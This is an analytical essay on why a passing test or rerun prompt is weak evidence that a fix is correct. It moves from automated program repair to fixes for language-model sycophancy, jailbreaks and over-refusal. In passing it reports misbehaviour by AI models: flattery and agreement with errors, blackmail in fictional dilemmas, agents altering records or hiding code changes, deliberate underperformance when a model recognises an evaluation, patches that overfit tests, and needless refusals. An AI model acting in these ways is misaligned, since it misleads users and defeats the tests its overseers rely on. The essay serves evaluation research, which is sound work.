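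### From "it worked" to "the diagnosis was right"

Written out in full, the inference from a successful patch to a correct diagnosis has four premises:

1. If the diagnosis is right, correcting what it blames will make the failing test pass.
2. The patch corrects what the diagnosis blames.
3. The failing test now passes.
4. If the diagnosis were wrong, the test would still fail.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is usually false. Many different changes, at different places in a program, can make the same test pass. In Long and Rinard's experiments, as Wu and colleagues summarize them, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A wrong diagnosis could have led a repairer to any of those wrong patches, and the test would still have passed.

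A pass can still provide some support for a diagnosis. How much depends on how likely a pass would have been if the diagnosis were wrong:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if right) / P(pass if wrong)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer gives a diagnosis a 20 percent chance of being right. The patch is certain to pass the test if the diagnosis is right and has a 50 percent chance of passing if it is wrong. A pass then raises the chance that the diagnosis is right to 33 percent. If a patch based on a wrong diagnosis passed only 5 percent of the time, a pass would raise that chance to 83 percent. But if a coding agent keeps revising its patch until the test passes, a pass is likely whether or not the agent's original diagnosis was right, so it is almost no evidence for that diagnosis.

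### Correct repairs in different places

Comparing a patch's location with that of the developers' fix doesn't reliably show whether the patch addresses the cause of the fault either. Of the 177 correct patches that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, 12 changed a different place from the developers' fix.

In the PHP code for joining strings, Kali bypassed the branch for empty strings, which the developers rewrote. One programmer might say that this branch returned the wrong result, and another that the program never needed it. Both are right, and no test can distinguish the two repaired programs because they behave identically. A fault may therefore have no single true location, though an explanation of it can still be wrong about which inputs fail and why.

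### Wrong diagnoses by language models

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, checked what language models had understood about a fault separately from whether their patches passed. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (newer models now exist) 832 faults from Defects4J. The models had no tools and saw only the functions that the developers had changed, plus some tests in three of the four settings. In those three settings, each model wrote a patch and also did one of these tasks:

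- It picked out the tests that expose the fault from a longer list.
- It predicted which lines the failing tests would execute, before and after its patch.
- It wrote new tests to expose the fault.

Between 21.0 and 55.9 percent of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and setting. Two researchers then compared a random sample of 812 patches from the three settings with the developers' fixes, and consulted two colleagues with more experience to settle disagreements. They judged 590 of the patches (72.7 percent) wrong. The paper calls all of these "hallucinations", even those that don't compile.

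The most common error was incorrect causal localization, in which the model changed code that had not caused the fault. This happened in 271 patches (45.9 percent of the total), even though the models had been shown only functions that needed changing. In another 109 patches (18.5 percent), the model changed relevant code but took the wrong approach.

The models often lacked information, though. Localization errors affected 43 percent of the sampled patches when the models had to pick out the failing tests, and 31 and 26 percent in the two settings that gave them those tests. Cai and colleagues split long lists of tests into batches, and some batches contained no failing test. GPT-5 still produced passing patches for 149 of 404 faults from such batches. It can't have used a failing test to find these faults, but it may have recognized them from the code or remembered the published fixes.

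For this category, the researchers also used the developers' fix to judge where the cause lies, so they may have counted some valid repairs made elsewhere as errors. This matters only for patches that passed, and the counts don't separate those from patches that failed.

Cai and colleagues report that overfitting patches made up 16.38 percent of the errors. No whole number out of 590 gives that percentage, but 133 out of 812 does, so the figure may be the share of all the inspected patches instead. Either way, roughly 30 to 37 percent of the passing patches in the sample were wrong.

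Cai and colleagues give Chart-17, a fault in a Java charting library, as an example of overfitting. A method for copying a time series copied the items from position 0 to the last position, and it crashed on an empty series because the last position came out as −1. The developers made the method copy the whole object and its list of data instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a special case for empty series and kept the old approach for all others. Claude's patch fits the diagnosis that the method failed to handle empty series, while the developers' fix fits the diagnosis that it was copying in the wrong way. Cai and colleagues don't give an input for which Claude's version makes a bad copy, so the example shows that its patch was narrower than the developers' fix but doesn't clearly show that it was wrong.

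Closure-113 is a clearer case. Closure, a JavaScript compiler, has code that removes "require" statements, which name other code that a file needs. That code ran only if a value called "provided" was present. The developers extended the condition so that the code also runs if a certain setting is on. Claude removed the condition.

| Situation | Faulty program | Developers' fix | Claude's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
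| "provided" is present | runs the removal code | runs it | runs it |
| "provided" is missing, setting on | skips it (wrong) | runs it | runs it |
| "provided" is missing, setting off | skips it | skips it | runs it (wrong) |

Claude changed the right line for the wrong reason. Its patch treats the condition as unnecessary, when the condition was only too strict. A test with "provided" missing and the setting on would pass with either patch. (Cai and colleagues don't say whether Claude's patch passed the developers' tests.)

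Even when a patch passed, the model's account of the fault was often unreliable. Between 45.7 and 67.7 percent of the new tests that models wrote alongside passing patches were invalid. A valid test fails on the faulty program and passes on the developers' version. Some of the invalid tests didn't compile, which is little evidence about the diagnosis. But in 46 of the 185 flawed tests that the researchers classified, the model had left out the condition that triggers the fault. In one case, the developers of Mockito, a Java testing library, had added a check for whether two references point to the same object. Claude's test compared null with null and with other objects, which already worked. Nine other tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the model's patched version, but failed on the developers' version, so they matched the patch's behavior rather than the intended behavior.

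Passing patches tended to come with better answers. GPT-5 averaged 0.61 at picking out the failing tests for faults it patched successfully and 0.21 for the rest, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer. So a passing patch is some evidence of understanding, but Cai and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. Some faults may be easier both to explain and to repair.

### Wrong patches as clues

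A wrong patch can still help someone find the fault. Kali produced plausible but wrong patches for 24 defects. By Qi and colleagues' classification, the patches for 13 of these defects changed a line that the developers also changed. Five more changed the same function as the developers, 10 to 119 lines away. Another five changed a different function connected to the fix, for example by deleting a call to the function that the developers repaired. The last one, for the web server lighttpd, deleted error-handling code that another program had generated, and gave no useful clue.

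These clues are incomplete. For seven of the 13 defects where Kali found the right line, the developers also had to change code outside the function containing that line. For two others, Kali deleted code that the developers' fix put inside an "if" statement. Someone reading the deletion could correctly infer that this code sometimes ran when it shouldn't, but not that it should never run. Kali also found the right line partly because it starts from a ranking of suspicious statements.

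The idea of using patches as clues predates GenProg. In *Patches as better bug reports*, Weimer (2006) proposed it for tools that look for violations of a safety policy, such as a rule that a program must close every file it opens. The method adds a patch to the bug report as an example of how to avoid the violation, which programmers can use as a starting point or to understand what went wrong. Weimer (2013) later described the method as static and based on formal state-machine specifications. In a test on more than 70 reports about large Java programs, reports with a patch were three times as likely to be addressed, but this doesn't show that the programmers' repairs were correct.

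*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) measured whether 95 graduate students, software engineers and online workers correctly repaired real Java faults, with up to five faults each. For each fault, a participant received either the name of the faulty method or one of two generated patches, both of which reportedly passed the tests. The patch that developers and students had rated more acceptable in an earlier survey counted as high quality, and the other as low quality.

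| Aid | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 52 of 109 (48%) |
| High-quality patch | 82 of 116 (71%) |
| Low-quality patch | 37 of 112 (33%) |

After adjusting for the fault and the participant's type and experience, the benefit of the high-quality patches was statistically significant, but the harm from the low-quality ones was not (p = 0.09). So low-quality patches may mislead people, but this experiment doesn't firmly establish that they do. The quality labels also measure acceptability rather than correctness. One of the ten patches, as printed, replaces the condition "x >= 0" with "x > 0 or x >= 0", which changes nothing.

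High-quality patches helped most with the hardest fault, a missing condition in the JavaScript engine Rhino, which crashed five lines below where the condition belonged. With the high-quality patch, 70 percent of the repairs were correct, while nobody given the low-quality patch or only the method name repaired the fault correctly. For another fault, the low-quality patch deleted the whole body of a loop, and participants who saw it did as well as those given only the method name. Tao and colleagues suggest that the crude deletion made them suspicious. Some participants also doubted that generated patches address the root cause of a fault.

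*Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) reports that developers who knew the faulty line and also received five passing patches for it, one of them correct, produced no more correct repairs than developers who knew only the line. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the comparison group knew the faulty method but not the line, so a patch could also help by narrowing down the fault's location. This may explain why patches helped only in that experiment, although the faults and participants also differed.

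### Predictions that rival diagnoses don't share

A correct prediction about an untested input supports a diagnosis more strongly when rival diagnoses predict something else, because the prediction would then be unlikely to come true if the diagnosis were wrong.

The median program again provides an example. One diagnosis is that no condition covers b < c < a, and a rival is that the equality checks are wrong. The student's rewrite passes the failing test whichever is right, but the two diagnoses disagree about the faulty program:

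- For (9, 1, 4), the missing-condition diagnosis predicts no answer. The rival gives no reason to expect a failure, because no two numbers are equal. The program returns nothing.
- For (5, 5, 3), the missing-condition diagnosis predicts the correct answer, 5. The rival predicts trouble, because two numbers are equal. The program returns 5.

A programmer could also delete only the equality checks. If those checks had caused the failure, med(2, 0, 1) should now pass, but it still fails.

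Some correct predictions don't help to choose between diagnoses. For example, someone can predict which lines a failing test executes by reading the code, without knowing what is wrong with it. A new test that exposes the fault may not help either. For Closure-113, another test with "provided" missing and the setting on would fail on the faulty program, but it would pass with both the developers' version and Claude's patch. The useful test has the setting off. To write it, somebody has to know whether the compiler should run the removal code in that situation, and they can't learn that by running the program.

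A successful prediction rules out only the explanations that predict a different result. The result for (9, 1, 4) also fits the explanation that the median program fails whenever a is the largest number. To rule that out, the programmer needs an input such as (9, 4, 1), for which the faulty program correctly returns 4.

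## Whether the argument carries over to fixes of language-model behavior

Developers of language models often check a fix much as a repair tool checks a patch. After somebody finds prompts on which the model misbehaves, the developers change the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), its instructions or a filter on its replies. Then they rerun the same prompts and count the behavior as fixed if the replies are acceptable.

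*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a small example. Its author chose five past failures of coding agents and replayed each task with the project as it stood just before the fix, then with only that fix added. One agent had put an em dash in a cover letter despite instructions not to, and the fix was a script that blocks cover letters containing one.

A more familiar failure is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model calls the user brilliant and agrees. Suppose developers have collected 20 prompts like this one, each with a wrong subtraction, and want the model to stop agreeing.

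OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Two days after finishing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. Willison (2025) compared the two prompts and found that the old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, scoring the model's replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal.

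### Mapping the concepts

The table applies the terms from program repair to the 20 subtraction prompts.

| Program repair | Fix to a language model | Flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | The exposing prompts | The 20 prompts with wrong subtractions |
| Held-out tests | Prompts that played no part in building or choosing the fix | New errors, in new wordings, from someone who hasn't seen the 20 |
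| Plausible patch | A fix that clears every exposing prompt | The model gives the right answer to all 20 |
| Incomplete fix | The behavior returns when the wording changes | The model agrees if the user writes "My teacher got 5" |
| Regression | An unrelated answer that was right is now wrong | The model contradicts a user who says that Paris is in France |
| Functionality deletion | Blanket refusal | The model declines to check anyone's arithmetic |
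| Weak proxy | A faulty automated grader | The grader accepts "It is 5" because the reply contains no praise |

Researchers have already made some of these comparisons. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, look for "buggy neurons" and compute "neuron patches", which they compare to finding faulty lines of code and writing patches for them. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, study fixes for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help. They point out that a fix can pass a benchmark and still be a poor repair. It may block the original prompt but not a paraphrase, which corresponds to an incomplete fix, or it may also block harmless prompts with similar wording, which corresponds to a regression. Other comparisons are inferences from the program-repair literature: prompts that expose the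 bad behavior correspond to visible tests, blanket refusal to deleting functionality, and a faulty grader to a weak proxy.

Exposing prompts are a weaker test suite than the ones most repair tools get, because they contain only failing tests. When GenProg repaired a web server, for example, the patched server also had to deliver its front page. All 20 subtraction prompts contain an error, so a model that contradicts every user passes all of them. If nine in ten claims by real users were true (an invented figure), that model would be wrong about nine in ten claims. Developers usually run general benchmarks too, which partly serve as passing tests. But Canesse and colleagues found that a general knowledge score can stay almost unchanged while the model starts refusing harmless prompts similar to the repaired one.

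A fix can also remove something less obvious than the willingness to answer, such as the ability to revise an answer in light of new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that agreeing with a user's error is an excess of this useful ability. In their tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. However, Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from a credible source only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions were correct. The 20 prompts would not detect this problem, because a model that never revised its answers would pass them even though nobody could correct its mistakes.

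Vennemeyer and colleagues are more optimistic that a fix can be selective. They found that agreement with errors, agreement with true claims and praise correspond to different patterns inside a model, and that they could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the others. A fix for agreement with errors may therefore leave the praise in place. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Vennemeyer and colleagues' main analyses use only questions the model could already answer, while Shapira and colleagues include questions it initially got wrong and needs outside help to answer. The matter still isn't settled, since *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which suppressing sycophancy also suppressed agreement with users who were right.

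Automated graders, which are often language models themselves, can reject good outputs or accept bad ones. OpenAI traced one poor safety score for GPT-5.5 to requests to translate disallowed content, although its policies permit such translations. This is like a test that rejects a correct patch. *TerraProbe* (2026) reports the opposite error in a study of language models that repair Terraform files, which describe cloud computing setups. In ten cases, the model's edit satisfied a security scanner but didn't provide the protection the scanner was meant to check for. Nine of the ten involved the same scanner rule, which suggests that the rule at least partly caused the problem.

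In the flattery example, a grader might check only whether the model still agrees with the user. A model that used to say 5 and now says it isn't sure would pass without giving the right answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) therefore treats uncertain answers as a separate category and notes that reducing agreement with false beliefs doesn't necessarily restore correct answers.

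### The argument in premises

The argument against relying on the exposing prompts has three premises:

1. The exposing prompts shaped the fix.
2. Many possible changes would clear those prompts without removing the behavior.
3. Nothing else made the developers much more likely to find a change that removes it.

If all three hold, passing the prompts when they are rerun is weak evidence that the behavior is gone, though the fix may still be a good one.

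The argument is an inference from program repair, but language-model researchers have defended parts of it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas reduced the behavior in the original tests but not in held-out audits. They conclude that training directly on a test for a broad failure like this one is "likely to narrowly fix the symptom".

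The prompts can shape a fix to different degrees. They clearly shape it if the developers train on them or on close copies. They also shape it if the developers read them before writing a new instruction, or try several fixes and keep the one that scores best. Anthropic's most efficient training data, conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, looked nothing like the blackmail test. But Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on that test, so its results probably influenced their choice. The model's improvement on a separate audit is therefore better evidence than its score on the test.

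Developers can also overfit a model to a grader. OpenAI's system card doesn't specify whether the same grader produced both the sycophancy scores used as rewards in GPT-5's training and the scores OpenAI reported afterwards. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the grader detects, even if every prompt in the evaluation was new.

Some changes would make the model pass the 20 prompts but leave the behavior in place. For example, the model could learn to check only subtractions, or to disagree whenever a message starts with "I believe". Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, on a subtler possibility. Adler says that developers who tell a model not to be sycophantic might teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

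Evidence shows that some fixes to language models pass a test without removing the behavior, but nobody knows how common these are among all the changes that would pass, or whether they outnumber the fixes that do remove it. Long and Rinard could count the correct patches among the plausible ones, but developers can't list the possible changes to a language model's billions of weights.

The strength of the argument also depends on how broadly the developers define the behavior. If they claim only that the model no longer accepts wrong subtractions in this wording, the 20 prompts cover most of the claim. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a single jailbreak, but regard blackmail as a sign of a broader problem. In later work, Anthropic tested a wider range of simulated settings and found other failures, including agents that altered records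 or hid a code change. These failures make the blackmail fix incomplete only if it was meant to prevent harmful actions in general.

### Fixes that start from a hypothesis

When a tool edits code at random, there is no reason to expect its patch to work beyond the tests, but developers of language models often have a reason to expect their fix to generalize. For example, they may discover that training rewarded replies that users liked, and that users tend to like agreement. They then remove this reward and predict that the model will stop agreeing with errors of every kind. Their confidence rests mainly on the evidence for that explanation, and the 20 prompts test only one of its consequences. The third premise is false here, because the developers had more than the prompts to guide them toward a fix that works generally.

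OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o failure is of this kind. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial individually, and they may have caused the problem only in combination. A developer who removed only the new reward would have had a good reason to, but could still have left part of the cause in place.

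Restoring the previous version avoided this difficulty because it removed all the changes at once, so OpenAI didn't need to know which one was responsible. It also removed whatever the update had improved. The restored version may itself have been somewhat sycophantic, since OpenAI had discussed such risks in GPT-4o for some time.

Other fixes come from a process much closer to a search. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in other models. Claude repeatedly read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested it. In one run, it made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception. This resembles GenProg's loop of generating and validating patches, except that Claude's proposals draw on published research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals used the same published technique. Research can steer such a search toward good fixes, much as training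 on human fixes did for Prophet, but with that many attempts, some may score well by luck or by exploiting a weakness in the benchmark. Anthropic therefore also tested the methods on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the search.

### Whether training generalizes better than a code edit

The "return 1" patch for the median program does exactly what its text specifies. Training a language model adjusts weights that the model uses for many different prompts, so 20 examples about subtraction may also change how it responds to a mistake about history. If a single rule about false claims is easier to learn than 20 separate answers, a general fix may even be the most likely result, the opposite of what happens in program repair. Anthropic's advice conversations support this view, because a model that learned from them to advise a user then behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself.

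Generalization isn't guaranteed, though, as Anthropic's training on close copies of the test showed. A model can also generalize the wrong rule. "Check what the user claims" and "contradict the user" fit all 20 prompts equally well, just as several conditions fit the values that Nopol had recorded. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test for this problem, in which simulated users suggested the right answer to questions that a model had got wrong. The results confirmed that simply training models to be skeptical can make them reject true information. So training can spread a fix further than a code edit would, whether the fix is good or bad.

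The question predates today's chatbots. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) patched a small neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions to correct its behavior on one set of inputs, then checked whether the correction also held when both aircraft flew 50 kilometers per hour faster.

### Prompts as a sample of use

Unlike a patch, which has to work on every input, a chatbot may be good enough even if it accepts one false claim in a thousand. If developers draw prompts at random from real conversations, the failure rate on those prompts estimates the failure rate in use. They don't need to test every possible rewording, because common wordings will be common in the sample.

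For GPT-5, sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test messages seem to have predicted the improvement in real use fairly well. On the fixed set, which resembled real traffic, the score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64 percent. Among real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones. The comparison is rough, because a score and a frequency are different measures and OpenAI calls the results from real users preliminary.

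Prompts that expose a failure are rarely a random, held-out sample. Each prompt was collected because the model failed on it, and people share the failures they find most striking. Developers can start from a random sample instead, but it is no longer held out once they use it to build the fix.

Real traffic also doesn't help if developers measure the wrong thing. Before releasing the April 2025 update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and the results suggested they liked it. Their prompts were real, but their approval was a weak proxy for good behavior, since OpenAI says user feedback can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

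A random sample can miss failures that are rare but serious, and what people use a model for can change. OpenAI gives emotional dependency as an example of an important but apparently uncommon problem. It also reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took users' recent conversations with the previous model and had the new model rewrite the last reply. This keeps the prompts realistic. But the earlier replies still come from the old model, so the method can't show how a conversation would go if the new model had flattered the user from the start.

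### Where the comparison breaks down

Most programs give the same output every time for the same input, while a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. It may answer 6 when the developers rerun a prompt and 5 when a user sends the same prompt the next day, so one clean rerun is weaker evidence than one passing test. When collecting failures, Canesse and colleagues avoid this variation by having the model always choose the most likely next word, but many products don't run their models that way. The variation also makes the definition of a correct patch too strict for language models, since developers can often aim only for a low failure rate. This counts in favor of fixes that reduce a behavior without eliminating it.

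Language models also lack a reference patch like the developers' fix that methods such as RGT depend on. Often there is no precise specification for fixing sycophancy either, since the difference between politeness and flattery isn't clear in the way the answer to 18 − 12 is. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. After feedback that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI announced that it would add touches like "Good question", which it said were not flattery. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before, a change that one person could call a regression and another an improvement.

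Even on factual questions, the right behavior isn't always to give the true answer. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model should be judged by whether it responded sensibly to the evidence it had, because a credible source can be wrong and an unsupported guess can be right. This makes it harder to show whether a fix has overfitted. Developers can still look for regressions by comparing the model's answers before and after a fix, but, as with programs, this won't reveal an incomplete fix.

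A change to one function in a program usually can't affect code that never uses that function. But Gu and colleagues write that updating any of a language model's parameters inevitably affects its existing abilities. A reviewer also can't read a list of changed weights as they would read a code patch. A fix may therefore cause regressions on prompts very different from those that exposed the original problem, so the case for wider testing is stronger for language models than for programs.

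This applies less to filters. The script that blocks em-dashes doesn't change any other character, and it can overfit only in the ways that any program can. A new system prompt falls in between, because it affects every conversation, but developers can read it and easily remove it.

A language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, whereas the median function treats (2, 0, 1) the same way whether the numbers come from a test or a user. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* examined whether GPT-5 recognizes evaluations and found that it sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities. If the 20 prompts look artificial, good replies may show only that the model does well when it recognizes a test.

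Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so that training data could not have included it. The models could still have identified the scenario as a test because it was artificial. Training on similar scenarios may make tests easier to identify, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misbehavior harder for developers to detect without making it much rarer.

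## Testing a language-model fix beyond the prompts that exposed the failure

If good replies to the prompts that exposed a failure are weak evidence that a fix works, developers need other tests. Recent studies have tested fixes on reworded prompts, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and benchmarks not used to build the fix. Some fixes barely worked beyond the prompt they were built to address, while others also worked on new benchmarks and larger models.

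### Harmful variants and harmless neighbors

Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench from failures they had observed in models, because a model that already refuses a prompt has nothing to repair. They sent 15,314 harmful requests from public jailbreak datasets to eight open models. They then used an automated classifier, a ranking and a manual review to select 400 replies that gave usable harmful help, 50 for each model.

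They tested four steering methods on four of the models. Steering leaves a model's weights alone and changes its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The simplest method, AST, replaces the activations h in some layers with

h′ = h + αr

where r is a direction associated with refusing and α sets the strength of the push. To estimate r, AST compares the activations for a harmless request followed by a refusal with those for the same request followed by a compliant reply. It pushes the model toward refusal whatever the prompt is, so it serves as a control, much like blanket refusal. CAST adds the same push only if the activations resemble those for harmful prompts. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the push for each prompt.

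For each failure, another language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change the wording, language, punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five keep the structure of the original prompt but have a harmless purpose, and five reuse its harmful words in a harmless question. A good fix makes the model refuse the original prompt and its 19 variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts. The table gives the results for two of the models, along with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

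| Method | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: harmless answered | Llama 8B: MMLU | Mistral 7B: harmful refused | Mistral 7B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 32.2 | 99.2 | 62.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.2 | 95.8 | 51.7 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 77.2 | 96.0 | 50.2 |
| AST (control) | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 40.4 |
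| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 91.4 | 60.8 |

Without any fix, the models already refused almost a third of the harmful prompts, even though each set started from a prompt that had drawn a harmful response. Many of these failures therefore disappear when the wording changes slightly. Someone who tested only the repaired model on reworded prompts would credit the fix with refusals that the original model also gave.

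With AST, Llama 8B refused as many harmful prompts as it did with the best of the selective methods, but it did worse on the harmless neighbors, answering fewer than half of them.

General ability and harmless neighbors also have to be tested separately. CAST lowered Llama 8B's score by only 0.07 points on MMLU but by 26.3 points on harmless neighbors. AlphaSteer lowered Mistral 7B's score by 10.3 points on MMLU and 3.4 points on the neighbors. Results also vary with the type of neighbor. On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer caused few refusals of harmless prompts that contained harmful words but many refusals of those that shared the harmful request's structure.

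Results from one model may not hold for another. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, the ranking of AlphaSteer and AST reversed. AlphaSteer refused more of the harmful prompts (79.7 percent, versus 62.5 for AST) but answered fewer of the harmless ones (74.8 percent, versus 94.5).

Canesse and colleagues tested the steering methods on new prompts, but they had trained and tuned the methods on prompts that included the same kinds of variant and neighbor, so an unfamiliar kind of rewording might give worse results. The score for harmless prompts also counts any reply that isn't a refusal, even a useless one, as a success. The classifier that detected refusals agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92.6 percent of 202 replies.

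### Repairs to neurons and facts

STAR, Gu and colleagues' method for models that write code, changes the weights instead. It treats a failure as a single wrong token. It finds the neurons that contributed most to that token, calculates a change that would make the right token more likely, and uses it to guide a short round of training.

The main experiment tests each repair on the example used to make it. On this test, STAR raised the share of correct tokens in shell commands from 59 to 99 percent for StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion weights, when it repaired several failures together.

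Gu and colleagues tested for side effects on a separate set of 450 examples. After each repair, they tested the model on nine related examples that needed the same token (generalization) and 14 unrelated ones that needed a different token (specificity). The table compares STAR with MINT, an earlier method that changes one neuron at a time, and with SGD, or ordinary training. Each cell gives the generalization score, then the specificity score. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

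| Method | CodeLlama | StarCoder2 | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 0.007 / 0.993 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.001 / 1.000 |
| SGD | 0.988 / 0.039 | 0.959 / 0.336 | 0.904 / 0.525 |
| STAR | 0.925 / 0.114 | 0.929 / 0.683 | 0.378 / 0.891 |

MINT's repairs had almost no effect beyond the repaired example. Its scores on StarCoder2 are about what a repair that changed nothing would get. SGD strongly affected the related examples, but it also affected the unrelated ones. Gu and colleagues combine the two scores as 2GS/(G + S), which is low if either G or S is low. By this measure, STAR is the best of the three methods on CodeLlama and StarCoder2, but SGD beats it on OpenCoder. The scores reflect how far a repair moved token probabilities, so a high generalization score doesn't prove that the related answers became correct.

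In one example, a repair caused a new error. The correct command specified a number of "nodes" and ended in "path/to/job.sh", but StarCoder2 wrote "script" instead of "job". After STAR repaired the failures one at a time, the model wrote "job" correctly but also used it in place of "nodes", which it had previously got right. With ordinary training, the model got this whole command right. Gu and colleagues conclude that such repairs don't generalize as well as intended and can disturb normal behavior.

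Research on model editing, which changes a model's weights to give a new answer to a factual question, has found similar problems. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a consensus that edits generalize extremely poorly and often overfit, but reports that several older editing methods generalized unexpectedly well on recent models in ordinary chats. It explains that many versions of a model fit the same edits, and that the editing algorithm determines which one the developer gets, for reasons researchers don't yet understand well. This resembles the problem of choosing among plausible patches in program repair.

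Edits can also damage unrelated abilities, especially when there are many of them. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), editing thousands of facts at once with MEMIT or AlphaEdit substantially reduced scores in mathematics, sentiment analysis and logical inference. In *ManiEdit* (2026), models edited with either of two methods scored nearly zero on three language tasks after 100 sequential edits. These tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score far above zero, and the edited models had probably stopped giving usable answers. *FisherEdit* (2026) found smaller but noticeable losses in programming and science questions with AlphaEdit and another method, RECT.

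Each of these three papers also introduces a method that does much better, so the damage isn't inevitable, though the researchers had an interest in showing that older methods fail. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no observable loss on six general benchmarks after editing a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. A behavioral fix may also involve far fewer changes than hundreds of edits, so these results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how much damage a fix will do.

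### Over-refusal after safety training

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal or false refusal. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that such training blocks more than 95 percent of unsafe prompts on two benchmarks but causes false refusals.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?". A model that has learned to react to the word "shoot" refuses both. They split the refusals in the training data into a standard statement of refusal and an explanation. The standard statements encouraged models to rely on superficial cues, while training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety comparable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly attributes false refusals to models learning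 to associate refusal with harmless phrases that happen to occur in harmful training prompts. The Nopol patch likewise relied on the value of "repeat", which happened to separate the passing tests from the failing ones.

Both studies found ways to reduce over-refusal, so it isn't an inevitable result of making a model safer. But a test set that contains only harmful prompts can't detect it.

### Fixes that did generalize

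Chen, Wen and Kirchner report much better generalization in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In this Anthropic experiment, Claude searched for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying them on small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

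Claude received scores on three to five benchmarks that tested the same misbehavior in different ways. Each score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If training raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, the method closed half of the gap to 1.0. Claude tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. Under the researchers' rules, a benchmark with no improvement made the whole score zero, so a method had to improve all of them.

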